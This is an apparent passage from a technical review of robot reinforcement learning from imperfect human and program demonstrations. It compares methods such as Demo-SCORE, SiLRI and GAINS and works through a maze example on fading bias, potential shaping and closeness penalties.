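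A second group learned only how promising each state was, and began with the same Q-value for every action in a state. This group started near zero, didn't collapse, and reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps for most single faults. Both groups still received some advice while exploring. The comparison is imperfect because the second group also learned from the program's failed runs and from complete returns. But like the row of squares, it suggests that a poor demonstrator's values can be more useful than their actions.

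The kind of mistake also mattered. When the program tried to pick up the key by acting randomly, it still earned about 0.88 on its own because it soon succeeded by chance. When it searched randomly for the box, it earned about 0.2, and the learner needed nearly the whole run to recover.

### Human and program demonstrations compared

Most studies of poor demonstrators use programs, but people may cause different problems. Sun and colleagues compared the two in experiments with a robot arm and a larger obstacle. The arm has a digital twin, a simulation that cameras update to match the real workspace. When the simulated arm fails, a person can demonstrate a solution in virtual reality and training resumes.

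Ten demonstrations came from a nearly optimal program, ten from a person who reached the target every time without touching an obstacle, and ten from a poor program, all copies of a single run. The table shows how many of six training runs reached a 90% success rate and stayed there. Without demonstrations, five of six did. The ranges cover two versions of the method.

| Demonstrations | Imitation loss | Filtered imitation loss | Separate clone |
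|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal program | 5 | 5 | 5–6 |
| Human, complete | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Human, stopping short of the target | 0 | 0 | 3–5 |
| Poor program | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A method that works with a program's clean demonstrations can still fail with a person's. The choice of method hardly mattered when the nearly optimal program gave the demonstrations, but it determined whether the learner succeeded when the demonstrations were successful human runs. The human runs took 43 steps on average and the program's took 33, and the person probably acted less consistently, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

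Demonstrations from the poor program caused the clearest harm. At the end of training, learners without demonstrations succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 7.3% for those with the plain imitation loss and 3.5% for those with the filtered one. The separate clone limited the damage and gave a better start, with an average success rate of 35% to 44% over the first 50,000 steps, compared with 28% without demonstrations. But the learner without demonstrations later overtook it, so the clone had no lasting benefit.

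### Selecting demonstrations by what the robot can do

One way to handle demonstrations of uneven quality is to discard the worst. Success alone is a poor criterion for keeping a demonstration, because a person may succeed in a way that the robot can't copy reliably. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon easily slips out of a robot's gripper (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025, *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*).

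Their method, Demo-SCORE, tests strategies on the robot:

1. Train a cloned policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it at several stages of training and record which runs succeed, using fewer than 100 runs in total.
3. Train small networks to predict success from the robot's state, and keep the one that predicts best on runs from the last stage.
4. Average its predictions over each demonstration, and discard demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's own runs.
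5. Train the policy again on what remains.

Checking across stages helps keep the network from memorising the quirks of one version of the policy. Chen and colleagues report success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher with the selected demonstrations than with the full set. The final policy learns by imitation, so these results don't show how much the selection would help a reinforcement learner. Selection might even remove a strategy that the robot could master with practice.

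Selecting good demonstrations is harder without any measure of success. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate what share of each demonstrator's actions is optimal by comparing demonstrators with one another. Their method can separate two kinds of behaviour, but it needs at least one answer from an expert to determine which kind is good. A trustworthy task reward could replace the expert's answer.

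### Uneven corrections and badly timed ones

A demonstrator's reliability can also change within a single task. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging up a decorative knot. The operators acted consistently when picking up the knot, but much less so in the stages that required precision. An imitation penalty of fixed strength would be too weak for the pickup or too strong for the precise stages.

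Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the human actions in each state. It then requires

distance between the robot's action and the average human action ≤ κ × σ(s)

where σ(s) is the spread of the human actions and κ is a constant. Suppose κ is 1 and people's movements vary by 2 millimetres when they grasp the knot and 10 when they hang it. The robot must stay within 2 millimetres of the average in the first case and may depart by 10 in the second. A separate network sets the strength of the imitation penalty in each state, raising it where the robot breaks the limit and lowering it where the robot is well inside.

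Zhao and colleagues report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, a saving of 18 minutes, and achieved 100% success on long tasks. The later ReF-HIL experiments partly support this. SiLRI did at least as well as HIL-SERL on every task, but its success rate never exceeded 55%. The method also treats consistency in the human's actions as a sign of quality, so it keeps the robot closest to the human even where the human makes the same mistake every time.

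Inconsistent timing is a separate problem for methods such as RLIF, which penalise the step before an intervention. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At ten actions a second, a 3.3-second difference moves the penalty by 33 actions.

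The same action may therefore lead to a penalty in one run and not in another. An ordinary critic learns only the average return, but GAINS trains critics to estimate the whole range of possible returns, and discards the highest estimates to limit overestimation. During practice, the robot samples several actions from its policy and takes the one whose worst outcomes have the highest average return.

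Suppose one action always returns 6, while another returns 10 four times in five and −1 otherwise. The second averages 7.8, but a robot that considers only the worst fifth of each action's outcomes chooses the first, because it compares 6 with −1. This caution can reduce reward during practice, but it need not determine the final behaviour, because the policy still trains on average returns.

GAINS had a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's, and it improved recovery from failures by 11% to 43% compared with the other methods tested. Its timing measurements come from only two operators, who watched recordings instead of controlling a robot, so timing may vary more or less in live interventions.

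### Filling gaps in states and views

No way of weighting old demonstrations can supply information about a state that nobody visited. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations*, have the robot request new ones during training. After each run, the software averages

| r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

over all the steps, which measures how far the critic's predictions were from what happened next. If the run is among the most uncertain tenth of recent runs, the robot requests a demonstration from the starting position of the most uncertain one.

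In eight simulated tasks, a robot had to adapt an existing policy, for example to a new object or an added obstacle. It learned faster and succeeded more often by requesting demonstrations than with methods that received them in advance. The requested demonstrations came from a pool recorded by one expert, and the software chose the one with the closest starting position, so the robot didn't always get exactly what it had requested.

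In two of the tasks, the policy came from a different robot arm, with seven joints instead of six. It could still transfer because its actions were target positions for the gripper, which both arms could reach despite their different joints. The second arm could not have used a recording of joint angles. Choosing actions that both bodies can carry out removes much of this problem before training starts.

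A different solution is needed when the demonstrator sees more than the learner. Kadkol and Wong used a demonstrator program that knew the position of every object, while the learner saw only a small area in front of it. The program could walk straight to a key that the learner couldn't see. They therefore trained a clone of the program that received only the learner's view, ran it, and used its results to estimate the state values. This gives the learner realistic estimates of what a policy with its limited information can achieve, though it can't recover the missing information.

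### Untrained people

There is little direct evidence on ordinary users. Taylor and colleagues cite work in which people without a robotics background differed significantly from roboticists in how they controlled a robot by keyboard, which affected how well some algorithms performed. They also found a link between gaming experience and how people flew a drone by remote control. They warn that many studies use partly trained programs in place of people, and that nobody knows how well the results apply to people. To make larger studies easier, they built HIPPO Gym, software that lets volunteers demonstrate tasks through a web browser.

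In the digital-twin experiment, an operator who had used virtual reality only occasionally needed 230 attempts to record ten complete demonstrations. In the other 220, the operator failed or touched something. Demonstrations that stopped short of the target were easier, with 10 successes in 77 attempts. The learner's data would have been much worse if it had included every attempt instead of only the accepted recordings.

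### What a minute of demonstration saves

The ten complete demonstrations lasted 43 seconds in total but took 35 minutes to collect. The operator rated the session's workload 60.8 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, and rated effort alone 90.

With the separate clone, training runs reached lasting success after about 92,000 steps on average, compared with 119,000 for the successful runs without demonstrations. At roughly two hours per 150,000 steps, that saved about 20 minutes of unsupervised computing but took 35 minutes of the operator's time. Both methods finished with a 100% success rate in testing, so running the learner longer was more efficient.

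The 2011 soccer experiments had the opposite result. Taylor and colleagues say that three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of learning, though the original results show a saving of 5.6 hours from about three and a half minutes of play. Each minute of demonstration therefore saved about 96 minutes of simulated play, or about 8 minutes of computing time. The demonstration was worthwhile unless a minute of the person's time was worth more than 8 minutes of the computer's.

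Human time can be worth much more when the learner can't solve the task alone within the budget, or when the robot is physical. When Sun and colleagues added a pillar to the workspace, learners without demonstrations failed every test after the full training time, while the separate clone with scripted demonstrations gave an 83% success rate. With a physical robot, someone usually has to watch it and reset the scene, so an hour of practice can take up to an hour of a person's time, and every collision may damage something. In the original workspace, the complete human demonstrations cut the number of practice episodes with contact from 422 to about 130. That reduction has little value in a simulator, but on a real arm it could justify 35 minutes of human work.

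### Ten mediocre demonstrations and a fixed budget

Suppose a learner has 5,000 episodes to find the exit of a simulated maze. It receives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Ten people have recorded a route of 60 moves, and all of them missed a turning near the start that would shorten the route to 40 moves. From that turning, the discounted return is 0.553 along the usual route and 0.676 along the shortcut, a gain of 0.123. A policy trained to imitate the recordings reaches the exit in 30% of episodes, while random movement almost never does.

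A fading bias lets the clone control a whole episode with probability ψ, which starts at 1 and halves every 500 episodes. The clone produces about 216 successful runs, most of them early, and the learner can train its Q-values on them. By the end, ψ has fallen to 0.1%, and the learner has controlled about 4,280 episodes itself. If it takes one of four actions at random 10% of the time, it tries the missed turning about 107 times. It still has to get through the shortcut on one of these tries, so success isn't certain, but the method doesn't prevent it.

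A potential can assign each square on the route its discounted value and every unvisited square 0. This leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the learner useful feedback at every step. But taking the turning to the shortcut now brings an immediate penalty of 0.553, which the learner recovers only when it rejoins the route, so the shortcut looks terrible until the learner has completed it. Extending the turning's potential into the unvisited squares reduces the immediate penalty to 0.006. The potential also needs a suitable scale and starting Q-values, and finding them may use up part of the budget.

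**A lasting closeness bonus.** Suppose the clone takes the turning 1% of the time, and the learner pays the KL penalty from earlier with weight β. Even if it has perfect Q-values and the rest of the shortcut costs nothing extra, its best policy takes the turning this often:

| β | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.02 | 83% |
| 0.01 | over 99% |

A small β weakens the guidance when the learner needs it most, even if it seems to solve the problem. Early in training, a Q-value is quite likely to be off by 0.1. That error multiplies the odds of a wrong move by 2.7 when β = 0.1, but by about 22,000 when β = 0.01, so the demonstrations hardly matter at the smaller value. No fixed β works well both early and late in training, so it would be better to start with a high β and reduce it, which turns the bonus into another fading bias.

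The fading bias is the best choice here because it reliably leads the agent to the reward and leaves most of the budget for improvement. A potential could be added if a few short trials show that its scale works. The lasting bonus would make sense only if leaving the usual route had a drawback that the reward omitted, such as surprising people in a corridor.

With 300 episodes, the choice is less clear. If ψ halves every 30 episodes, the clone provides only about 13 successes and the learner tries the turning about six times. The learner is unlikely to master the shortcut, so it would lose little from a lasting bonus, which might help it keep the clone's modest skill.
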